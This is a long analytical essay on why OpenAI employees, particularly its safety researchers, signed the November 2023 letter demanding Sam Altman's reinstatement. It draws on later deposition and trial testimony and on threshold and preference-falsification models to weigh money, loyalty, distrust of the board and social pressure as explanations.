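The main objection to the financial explanation is that the safety researchers missing from the last leaked list also held PPUs and had the same sale pending at the same price. If equity had decided it, alignment researchers should have signed at about the same rate as everyone else, but the researchers who wrote the neuron paper signed at a lower rate. Not all of those missing were newcomers with nothing to sell, since Leike had held an earlier post at the company.

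A defender of the financial explanation can reply that the non-signers had the same incentive but gave it less weight. For someone who suspected that the directors had good grounds for removing Altman, signing meant helping to remove the people who were supposed to keep the company to its mission, and an expected gain of $2,000 would do little to offset that. At least one non-signer, Kokotajlo, later put his equity at risk on principle by refusing to sign an exit agreement when he left. This reply is plausible, but if it is right, signers and non-signers were separated by their beliefs about Altman, the board or the company's purpose rather than by money.

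Not signing didn't cost researchers much money either. By the figures above, a researcher who still hadn't signed late on Monday was giving up perhaps $200 in expected value. When Altman came back, the sale went ahead for signers and non-signers alike. A researcher could have wanted the payout as much as anyone and still left the signing to others.

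## The case that loyalty to the company and its mission decided it

If signers and non-signers held the same kind of equity, they may have differed in their loyalties. Commentators often attribute the letter to loyalty without saying what the staff were loyal to. Some employees were loyal to Altman, some to their colleagues, and some to OpenAI as the place where they thought AI safety work would matter most. Only this last loyalty gave safety researchers a reason to sign that salespeople lacked, and a researcher could feel it while thinking badly of Altman.

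### Altman and the people who worked with him

Platformer described Altman as a popular leader inside the company and judged that the directors were never going to win a fight with him. Earlier in 2023 he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he still approved every hire, so most of the staff had joined with his personal consent. He also raised the company's money. ChatGPT was nowhere near profitable, and a former employee called OpenAI "a money incinerator", so a researcher whose experiments needed a lot of computing power had a practical reason to want him back. The staff knew the outside directors much less well. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met.

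Yet two of the most senior signatories, Murati and Sutskever, did not trust Altman. Murati, whose name comes first on the list, said in recorded testimony that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she still wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever's memo to the directors accused Altman of lying, and he said in his deposition that most of its screenshots had come from her. Murati had therefore supplied much of the existing evidence against Altman, although the letter she signed complained that written evidence was missing. As chief technology officer she also oversaw the safety teams, and the researchers under her could likewise have signed without trusting Altman.

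Loyalty to colleagues is a more plausible motive, since many of them had something to lose. Some employees needed their jobs to stay in the United States, and a researcher with plenty of other offers could have signed for their sake. A research group is also more valuable together than split up, whoever employs it. Old friendships mattered too, at least among the company's leaders. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" before the firing, and Sutskever reportedly officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019. On Monday, Sutskever wrote that he loved "everything we've built together", addressing people he had worked with for up to eight years.

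But loyalty to colleagues could also have kept a researcher from signing. Leike, Wu and Burns had not signed by the last leak, so a member of the Superalignment team whose first loyalty was to one of them might have held off too. Attachment to a team may explain why members of the same group made the same choice, but it doesn't explain why one group signed and another waited.

### How saving OpenAI could serve safety

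The most interesting form of the loyalty explanation requires no affection for Altman or anyone else. A researcher who cared only about safety could have reasoned as follows:

1. Without Altman, OpenAI would probably collapse.
2. Its researchers would then move to Microsoft or scatter among rival laboratories, and the nonprofit board would control none of them.
3. The Superalignment team would lose its access to OpenAI's most advanced models and the computing power the company had promised it.
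4. Other companies would go on building powerful AI anyway, so the collapse would do little to slow the technology down.
5. Altman's return was therefore better for safety than his absence, even if the directors had been right about him.

This argument is a reconstruction, but OpenAI's executives made its first step themselves when they told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Murati's testimony supports the second step. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian account of reporting by Forbes, says she feared that researchers would leave for Google's DeepMind or for xAI, the company Musk had launched that July. A key part of her plan to hold the staff together was to rally them around Microsoft and Salesforce. She seems to have seen Microsoft partly as a fallback, since one large employer could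 at least keep the teams intact.

The computing power in the third step was the 20% that OpenAI had pledged in July 2023. Alignment researchers need computing power to train and test large models, because a method of control that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. A fifth of a leading laboratory's computing power was a very unusual offer in this field. The pledge was tied to what OpenAI had already secured, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If the total grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of it. Even so, no other employer had promised the team anything comparable. OpenAI later failed to honour the pledge, but in November it was only four months old, and the team had every reason to want the computing power it had been promised.

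At Microsoft, the team might have gone on working with similar models on the same machines, because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had the right to use its models in products such as Bing. But the team would have lost both the promise of a fixed amount of computing power and a board with the authority to put safety ahead of sales. A researcher who went to DeepMind or xAI would have had to start again with another company's models and priorities.

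The argument is weakest at the fourth step. Someone who thought OpenAI was speeding up a dangerous race might have welcomed its collapse. Many people read roughly that view into the alleged remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A safety researcher had to believe that rivals would soon take OpenAI's place, probably with the same people, before concluding that it was worth saving.

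Two researchers with the same values could still disagree about signing, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a researcher cares only about safety and gives a value of 1 to OpenAI surviving under its existing board. She gives a lower value, r, to OpenAI under Altman and new directors, and a value c to its collapse. If q is the probability that OpenAI collapses without Altman, she should want him back when

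r > q × c + (1 − q),

which, if c is below 1, is the same as

q > (1 − r) / (1 − c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 0.2. If she thinks Altman's return is only somewhat worse than the existing arrangement and sets r at 0.7, she should want him back once the chance of collapse passes 37.5%. If she trusts him less and sets r at 0.4, she should want him back only if the chance passes 75%. If she thinks him so dangerous that she sets r at 0.1, below the value of a collapse, she should never want him back.

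Each signature on the letter raised q. A researcher who preferred on Friday to keep the board could reasonably have preferred Altman by Monday, without learning anything new about his conduct or the directors' reasons.

This makes the mission argument flexible, perhaps too flexible. It can account for both Brundage signing and Kokotajlo not signing, if they differed about r or q. Without independent evidence of what each believed that weekend, it shows only that a committed safety researcher could have signed in good conscience, not that any particular one signed for this reason.

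### Sutskever's vote and his reversal

Sutskever is the best test of the argument because he led the Superalignment team, voted to remove Altman, then signed the letter, and has since answered questions under oath about both the vote and the signature.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said in his deposition that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. Toner testified that one starting point for the dismissal was when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, according to Fortune (2026). At the independent directors' request, he set out his evidence in a 52-page memo. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. He told the lawyers he had thought termination was the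 appropriate response.

He did not foresee the staff's reaction. Asked about a report that he had expected employees to cheer, he said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* says he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's proposal to hire Altman and the staff. If so, his alarm probably began with what he heard inside the company, including the executives' warning.

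On Monday Sutskever published his regret and signed the letter because he felt that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to his trial testimony in Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). In his earlier deposition, he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission, but that at that point the answer was "definitely" no. He therefore accepted the principle in the Charter but denied that it applied, much as a safety researcher following the mission argument would have done.

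He still told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. His second thoughts were about the board, which he thought had rushed, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice. In the deposition he also faulted himself for relying on what Murati had told him without checking it with the people concerned. He could therefore have signed the letter while still believing that Altman had deserved to go.

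Sutskever's account fits loyalty to OpenAI much better than loyalty to Altman, but it is less clear that safety was the reason for that loyalty. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him as saying, "I felt like I put my life into it", and reports that he said he simply cared for the company. He also testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". That gave him a safety reason for wanting the company to survive, but he explained his reversal mostly as a founder who could not bear to see it destroyed.

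Sutskever's response to another proposal that weekend also suggests loyalty to OpenAI. By his account, the directors discussed a merger on the Saturday with Anthropic, the rival laboratory that Dario Amodei had left his job as OpenAI's vice-president of research to start in 2021. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, and that the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. Someone who cared only about safety would have had to take the idea seriously, since it might have kept OpenAI's models and many of its researchers together under people who also worried about advanced AI. When the lawyers asked why he had opposed it, he answered, "I just didn't want to." He may have had unspoken reasons, such as doubting that the staff would accept Amodei. But his answer suggests that he wanted OpenAI itself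 to survive and would not have been satisfied with a safer successor.

Sutskever's testimony has limits. He gave it two to two and a half years after the events, while holding a stake in OpenAI worth billions, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He denied having worried about his equity that Saturday, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what he had believed it was worth. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original purpose and did not settle anyone's reasons for signing. Sutskever was also trying to undo damage he had helped to cause, a motive that applied less to ordinary researchers on his team, who had not voted for anything.

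### The threat to leave for Microsoft

Threatening to take OpenAI's staff to Microsoft was an odd way for signatories to preserve the nonprofit's mission, if that was their aim, because Microsoft answered to shareholders and had no comparable charter. If the directors had refused and the staff had left, the signatories would have brought about the outcome that the mission argument treats as a disaster.

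The usual reply is that the signers never expected to leave, and several employees did later describe the threat as a bluff. On this view, a safety researcher signed because they were confident that the directors would give way and that threatening to abandon nonprofit control would therefore preserve it. This reasoning is coherent but risky, because it made the mission depend on how three directors would respond to pressure, and they held out for most of Monday and Tuesday.

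Murati's lifeboat gives signers a better answer. If OpenAI was already likely to fall apart, a joint move to Microsoft was the second-worst outcome, and it was sensible to plan for it. Some outside commentators made the same point about the safety teams, arguing that if Microsoft was going to build the leading models, safety researchers would do more good there than at an OpenAI that most staff had left. This answer is convincing only if OpenAI would have collapsed whether or not the staff signed. Anyone who thought the company could survive a bad week under Shear would have seen the letter itself as the main danger.

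### Removing the directors who could overrule Altman

Even if the plan worked, the signatories would bring Altman back by removing the directors, the only people who could legally dismiss him. A safety researcher who signed was asking for a chief executive whom those directors had just found less than candid to decide the Superalignment team's future. The 20% pledge would then depend largely on his goodwill.

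Signers could answer that they had asked for new independent directors, not for the board to be abolished, and that the nonprofit would keep its legal control. Sutskever said at the trial that he had never promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, explaining that its mission was "larger than its nonprofit or for-profit structure", according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. Someone who held that view could accept losing one set of directors without feeling that the mission was lost.

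The answer depends heavily on who would choose the replacements. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors in case Altman returned. WIRED reported that the Microsoft group vetoed at least two of them and that one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described this input as suggestions. Safety researchers who signed on Monday could not have known about the list, but they did know that Altman and OpenAI's largest investor would have a much stronger negotiating position than the outgoing directors.

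A signer might also have thought there was little left to lose, because a board that the staff could defeat in a weekend had never been much of a check. But the staff's victory would weaken the next board too. Any later director who considered dismissing Altman would remember that nearly the whole company, including several of the people in charge of safety, had threatened to leave if he was dismissed.

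## The case that distrust of the board decided it

A safety researcher could conclude that the directors were unfit to oversee OpenAI without liking Altman or needing the money. The employees gave this reason in the letter. It should have mattered most to safety staff, who needed the directors to be competent if the board was the last check on a dangerous technology.

### The complaints about how the board behaved

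The employees complained that the leadership team had repeatedly asked for specific facts and had never received written evidence. Nothing disclosed since contradicts them. On Friday the directors had published one sentence about candour. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), they added on Sunday that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Neither statement included an incident, a date or a document. Lightcap and Shear had meanwhile denied that safety was the cause, although these researchers would most readily have given the directors the benefit of the doubt on safety. That left the researchers with an accusation of dishonesty that the directors wouldn't explain.

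Written evidence did exist, in Sutskever's 52-page memo, and at least one of the leaders had heard the case in person. In one of the 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, though she didn't say how specific they had been. By Monday morning, the complaint may have been true only of written evidence. Ordinary researchers could not have known that, since they heard about the talks mainly from executives on one side of them.

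The charge of bad faith is harder to judge. Altman asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were about to install someone else. But he had also told her that he and Nadella had turned down a new "configuration" that D'Angelo was still trying to get the board to agree to. Directors who disagreed with each other could have sent the same mixed signals without meaning to deceive anyone.

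The employees had the dates of Murati's replacement right. The four directors named her interim chief in the document they signed on Thursday 16 November to dismiss Altman, and they dropped her on Sunday. A board that went through three chief executives in three days did not look as if it had planned beyond Friday. Murati was trying to reverse the directors' decision, which gave them a reason to replace her, though an awkward one to announce. According to Murati's own texts, D'Angelo knew that she had already rehired Altman. Toner testified that Murati did not want the post unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. No board could easily have kept her on those terms. But the directors had chosen her without making sure of her support, and that mistake is about as good evidence of incompetence as anything in the letter.

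### The remark about destroying the company

OpenAI's executives argued that the company's collapse without Altman would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Toner, a director, told them that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever remembered her answer as blunter than his paraphrase.

Toner was also under legal pressure at the time. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports her saying that a company lawyer had warned her that the firing might bring OpenAI down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. Such a warning would give a director good reason to point out that her duty is to something other than the company's survival.

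Her remark follows from OpenAI's Charter. The directors' primary duty was to humanity, and the company was a means of carrying it out. If the company ever made AGI more dangerous for the world, closing it would serve that duty better than keeping it open. The Charter already covered a milder case. If another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. So a director who denied that OpenAI's destruction could ever be consistent with the mission would have been putting the company first. Calling an outcome consistent with the mission is also a weaker claim than recommending it.

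A safety researcher who knew the Charter could accept the whole argument and still be alarmed, because the principle applies only in an emergency and the directors had not described one. Toner later told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about trust, not AI safety, and she wrote after leaving the board that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. A lack of candour may be a good reason to replace a chief executive, but it is a much weaker reason to accept the loss of the whole company, including its safety teams.

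The best reply on the directors' behalf is that a board that gives way whenever the staff threaten the company with collapse can never remove a chief executive they want to keep. A company building AGI under such a person has no effective oversight. Safety researchers might have taken that argument seriously, but the directors never made it to them in public that weekend.

### Leike's call for the directors to resign

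Early on Monday, at about the time the letter became public, Leike posted that he thought the board should resign. Leo Gao, a member of his team who was also missing from every leaked list, liked the post. Aschenbrenner, another non-signer, agreed that the board should go.

Leike could hold that view and not sign because signing meant demanding the directors' resignation, asking for Altman and Brockman back, endorsing a list of accusations and threatening to join Microsoft, all at once. Someone who thought the directors had failed might have wanted a better board and a proper inquiry before anyone decided whether Altman should return, but the letter didn't offer that option. Leike may also have thought that a public statement under his own name was enough, or he may have signed after the last leak.

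His case counts against the view that distrust of the board decided who signed. If some of the best-known non-signers also distrusted the directors, distrust alone can't explain why their colleagues signed and they didn't. It may still have been necessary for many signers, since a researcher who trusted the directors would have needed another strong reason to demand their removal. Someone who already distrusted them only had to find the rest of the letter tolerable.

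### Why the directors moved fast and said little

Toner gave the fullest public account of the directors' reasoning in a May 2024 interview with The TED AI Show. She said that once they had decided to replace Altman, they were sure he would do everything in his power to undermine them if he suspected it, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

Depositions in Musk's lawsuit show why they might have thought so. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's account of an April 2023 email in which Altman suggested that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest. Toner thought that the conflict fell short of the standard the directors had agreed on, and that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. In October, she said, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board as well. Two of the three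 independent directors had thus faced attempts to remove them within about seven months. If Toner had left and an ally of Altman had taken her seat, a vote to dismiss him would have split the board three to three.

The need for surprise explains the directors' secrecy before Friday, but not their silence afterwards. Toner's interview suggests that one published example might have looked petty. She said that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, and that the directors stopped believing him only after years of such incidents. The directors may also have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, and people familiar with their thinking told reporters that the directors felt bound by confidentiality. After Toner left the board, she was advised to say nothing during the outside inquiry. None of this fully explains why the directors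 could not describe even one or two incidents to 770 employees who were deciding whether to resign.

The incidents came out slowly. In her deposition, McCauley confirmed six that had contributed to the decision:

- Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board;
- his claim that three enhancements to GPT-4 had the approval of the joint safety board, a panel that reviewed new models before release;
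- his failure to tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without that panel's review;
- his failure to tell them about ChatGPT before its release;
- his alleged misrepresentation that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board;
- his alleged misrepresentation that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the panel's review.

Toner also said in 2024 that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. D'Angelo learned of possible conflicts over the fund from guests at a dinner. When a lawyer suggested to Altman in May 2026 that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", he denied it and said he had not misled anyone in the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

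Four of McCauley's six incidents concern the oversight of safety, which seems to conflict with Toner's statement that the firing wasn't about AI safety. The two are compatible because the directors claimed that they couldn't find out whether OpenAI's safety procedures were working, not that a particular model was dangerous. They said they couldn't believe what Altman told them about those procedures. By Toner's account, he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes several times. A safety researcher might well have called that a safety problem, though most people would call it a question of trust.

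The directors had also been trying to appoint an AI safety specialist to the board, and had considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock over the appointment and generally preferred candidates from commercial start-ups. Safety staff would have recognised all four names, and some would probably have cared more about this dispute than about anything else the directors could have told them.

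### Murati's part in the case against Altman

Murati, the letter's first signatory, had supplied the board with complaints about Altman. According to Sutskever, D'Angelo was probably the director who asked him for the screenshots Murati supplied. Sutskever also testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had significantly advanced the directors' own.

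It is less clear that Murati wanted Altman fired. In her 2024 interview, Toner said two executives, whom she didn't name, had told the directors in October that they couldn't trust Altman, that he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI, and that they didn't believe he would change. They used the phrase "psychological abuse". Her later testimony makes it likely that these two were Murati and Sutskever. Murati described her complaints as "completely management related". She had raised some of them with Altman in a September 2022 document, objecting to constantly shifting priorities and a "do-everything and do it fast" approach.

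One of Murati's complaints concerned safety. Futurism reported her sworn testimony that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony matters because Sutskever's evidence on the subject was second-hand. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and that he had never asked Jason Kwon, whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. Murati had also told Sutskever a story that she attributed to Lightcap, and he had not checked it with Lightcap either. Murati, Lightcap and Kwon are the first three names on the letter.

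After the firing, Murati kept her part in it from the staff. Toner testified that she "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the directors had mattered. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati also did more than sign the letter. In their overnight texts, Altman asked her whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter". On Monday she told Kevin Scott of Microsoft that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

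Murati could honestly have believed both that Altman managed people badly and that the directors had handled his dismissal worse. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). But the staff saw only her opposition to the board. A safety researcher who read her name at the top of the letter would reasonably have taken it as a sign that the person best placed to know saw no merit in the accusations against Altman.

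### The law firm's review

In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, the journalist said that the departing directors made an outside investigation a condition of leaving. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman had led to the firing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that the firm had ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as the cause.

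WilmerHale's findings on process support the employees' distrust of the board. The directors had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. According to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024), they also failed to foresee that the firing would destabilise the company. Sutskever, who had voted with them, later made similar criticisms of the process.

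The firm was more even-handed about the decision itself, finding that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding is narrow, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not compel it to. Daily Journal reported that Taylor, the new chairman, also told reporters the old board had acted in good faith. His remark is the closest to an official answer to the employees' charge of bad faith, though he was talking about the dismissal rather than the negotiations they had complained about.

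Nobody outside can check how WilmerHale reached these conclusions. Farrow said the same firm had produced reports of hundreds of pages on Enron and WorldCom, and that some people inside OpenAI felt things had been covered up or deliberately left undocumented. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who testified for Musk and was hardly neutral, said nothing about the episode concerned her more than the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) quotes Toner and McCauley's joint response to the findings. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

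### Whether safety staff would have signed if they had known

The letter's defenders and the board's defenders now agree on much of what happened, but they still disagree about whether safety staff would have signed if they had known in November what came out later.

The disclosures about safety reviews are the best reason to think that some researchers would not have signed had they known about them, because they concern procedures these researchers worked on or relied on. The old directors also doubted the independence of Taylor and Hurd, the two replacements suggested in the letter. McCauley testified that Altman had already proposed Taylor for the board, and that Taylor may have raised his many connections to Altman as a concern. Toner said Altman had wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return as a director. Altman dropped the idea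 after the three independent directors objected. A researcher who wanted stronger oversight would have wanted to know this before signing.

At least one signatory from the safety staff later came to think badly of Altman. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Todor Markov, one of the twelve who made that request in April 2025, called Altman a "person of low integrity". Markov is number 617 on the list of 667. But he was objecting to what Altman had told staff about OpenAI's exit agreements, which became a scandal in 2024. His case shows that a signatory's opinion of Altman could fall sharply, but not that the directors' evidence would have been enough to cause this in November 2023.

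Murati and Sutskever, who knew most about the case against Altman, both signed. They were not typical, since Murati was running the company and Sutskever was trying to undo his own vote to remove Altman. Still, their signatures are some evidence against the claim that researchers would not have signed if they had known the facts.

Full disclosure would have hurt the directors as well. The staff would have learned that much of the memo was second-hand and that nobody had checked parts of it. They would also have heard about the Saturday talks on a merger with Anthropic. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that Anthropic's leaders at first expressed "excitement". Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner denies arranging the call and disputes Sutskever's recollection that the other directors favoured a merger. In November, the talks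 alone would have looked to many employees like an attempt to hand their company to a rival. Toner had also co-written a paper that October praising Anthropic. Sutskever thought that close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and he testified that he had at one point supported removing her.

In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, a researcher should want Altman back if the chance of collapse was above 37.5%. Learning of the six incidents could have raised that threshold to 75%. On Friday, before the resignations and the Microsoft offer, many safety researchers would have put the chance of collapse well below 75%, and a page of specific incidents might have kept them from turning against the board. By Monday morning about 500 colleagues had signed, and even a researcher who believed every word of Sutskever's memo could have put the chance above 75%.

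## The case that social pressure decided it

By Monday morning, researchers who had not signed the letter were in a minority at OpenAI that was shrinking by the hour. Colleagues could see whose names were missing, and so could Altman if he came back. Some researchers might have signed because staying off the list felt lonely or dangerous, regardless of what they thought of Altman, the directors or the tender offer.

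### How employees gathered the signatures

Employees signed a shared online document that showed who had already signed. OpenAI's executives were at the top, and the head of personnel was among the early signers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Threatened Exodus Would Upend Legal Team Operation* (2023) reported that the company's two most senior lawyers, chief strategy officer Kwon and general counsel Che Chang, also signed, along with dozens of their staff. An employee who felt pushed into signing would normally complain to the personnel department or the lawyers, and the heads of both had signed. The lawyers' signatures may also have reassured junior employees, who could assume that the company's own lawyers would not sign something that would get the staff into trouble.

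By the fourth day of the crisis nobody had slept much, and the first 500 or so people had signed overnight or before breakfast. A tired person judging a dispute among directors in the middle of the night can take the obvious shortcut of looking at what trusted colleagues have done.

Once the letter was public, employees began posting the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", according to The Guardian. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) compared the posts to the "I'm Spartacus" scene, in which captured rebels protect their leader by each claiming to be him. But unlike the rebels, who take a risk by speaking up, OpenAI employees on Monday probably risked more by keeping quiet.

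One researcher, whom The Guardian named only as Noam, wrote that "Everyone at @OpenAI is united" and that this was "not a civil war". Even by the highest count, 23 employees had not signed. His claim of unity included them, and they could correct it only by disagreeing in public.

The leaks also let people outside the company see who had not signed. Anyone could search the leaked names for a particular researcher, and readers soon checked them against the byline of the neuron paper. A researcher who had hoped that not signing would go unnoticed might find strangers discussing it.

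OpenAI's culture may have made it harder to decline to sign. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a 2025 book about the company, told Big Think that many Silicon Valley firms cultivate a sense of mission but that OpenAI "definitely took it to a different level". Her remark is about the company in general and doesn't show that anyone pressured a colleague that night. Better evidence comes from the employees who told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, though they spoke anonymously.

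### How thresholds can turn a few signatures into hundreds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 paper *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* shows how a crowd can act together even if hardly anyone in it would have acted alone. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. Someone who would act alone has a threshold of 0.

Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to act second, so only the first person would act. An observer would see a mass movement in the first case and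 a lone eccentric in the second, even though the two groups differ only in one person's threshold.

In symbols, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people have joined at one moment, F(n) will have joined at the next, and the process stops when

F(n) = n.

In the first crowd, each person who joins is enough to bring in one more, until all 100 have joined. In the second, one person joins unprompted, but nobody else is willing to join when only one person has, so the process stops there.

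A letter that starts with several names avoids this problem. If two people in the second crowd had signed together at the start, the total would have risen to three, then four, and so on until everybody had signed. The staff letter listed twelve senior people first. If those twelve also signed first, the letter could spread even if no ordinary employee was willing to be among the first dozen.

Under the model, even a safety researcher with serious doubts could have signed. Someone with a threshold of 400 would have ignored a letter with 50 names on Sunday night and signed the same letter on Monday morning, without changing their mind about anything in it.

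But a researcher might have waited for 400 signatures for reasons other than fear, such as thinking that so many colleagues probably knew something, or that the company would be worthless once 400 people had left. The speed of the signing also proves little, since 500 people who agreed with the letter from the start could have signed just as quickly. Nobody has measured the thresholds of OpenAI's staff, so the model shows only that a chain reaction was possible.

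### What near-unanimity reveals about private opinion

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a preference one does not privately hold, because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he described how people who speak up weigh how much their words will affect the outcome, how others will treat them, and how uncomfortable it is to misrepresent themselves. In a large group, one voice hardly affects the outcome, so the choice usually depends on the other two considerations.

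That fits the staff letter well. By the earlier arithmetic, one signature made little difference to the outcome, so withholding it would hardly have saved the board. Researchers were left to weigh the discomfort of signing, which the milder wording about resignation reduced, against the consequences of being seen not to sign.

Signing the letter was fairly safe whether or not Altman returned, while refusing was safe only if he didn't. If he returned, he would know which employees hadn't signed. If he didn't, the directors could hardly punish 700 people they needed to keep the company running. Holdouts also became more conspicuous as their number fell.

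Under this kind of pressure, a signature is weak evidence of what its owner thinks. Suppose that 99% of the employees who liked the letter signed it, and so did 90% of those who disliked it. Both figures are invented. Take a researcher who seemed equally likely to like or dislike it. If she signed, the probability that she liked it rises only from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

If she did not sign, it falls to

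0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9%.

So long as nearly everyone on both sides signs, a missing name reveals much more than a signature does. (Real absences reveal less than this, because some people were asleep or away.)

By the same reasoning, a total of 747 could mean that 740 people were enthusiastic and seven went along, or that 300 were enthusiastic and 447 went along. Kuran used his theory to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so suddenly in 1989, when people who had hidden their opposition found that their neighbours shared it. OpenAI's staff had no comparable moment of discovery. Nobody held a secret ballot, which might have shown how many of them really wanted Altman back.

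Murati seems to have hidden only part of her view. She wanted Altman back, apparently sincerely, and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing, Khaleej Times reported, but she kept quiet about her distrust of him. Kuran argued that people who hide their views also withhold the knowledge behind them, leaving others less informed. A junior researcher with private doubts about Altman could not learn that the letter's first signatory shared them, and might have concluded that the doubts were unusual.

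### Toner's explanation of the staff's behaviour

In 2024, The TED AI Show asked Toner why there had been so much pressure to bring Altman back. She began by saying that from "really pretty early on", people inside the company heard that there were only two options. Either Altman would return at once, "with no accountability" and with a new board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. She said those had never been the only options. The eventual deal matched neither, since D'Angelo kept his seat and the new board ordered an outside review.

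Toner sympathized with employees who accepted the choice as they heard it. Some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, she said, and others loved their teams, feared for their jobs or cared about the work. She added that the directors had not wanted the company to fall apart either.

This choice would have influenced safety researchers too. A researcher who believed that the only alternative to Altman was destruction would have considered collapse certain without him, and would have wanted him back unless she thought his return would be even worse. Toner did not say who had presented the choice this way, but OpenAI's executives had given the directors much the same warning.

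She thought the press had neglected another reason, "how scared people are to go against Sam". By her account, employees had seen Altman retaliate against people who criticised him. When others began calling for his return, those who had had terrible experiences with him found it very hard to object, because they feared he would make their lives miserable if he stayed in power. If she is right, some of the signatures were clear cases of preference falsification, in which employees publicly supported a return they privately opposed. She also said that managers at Altman's first start-up had complained about him to their board, but that helps explain why the directors fired him more than why the staff signed.

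Toner had a reason to favour this explanation, because a letter signed out of fear reflects less badly on the directors. She named no frightened employee and did not estimate how many there were, and as an outside director she did not work among the staff. Her best evidence is first-hand. She said the two executives who brought complaints to the directors in October 2023 had not felt comfortable sharing them before. If executives that senior had kept quiet about Altman, a junior researcher had more reason to do so.

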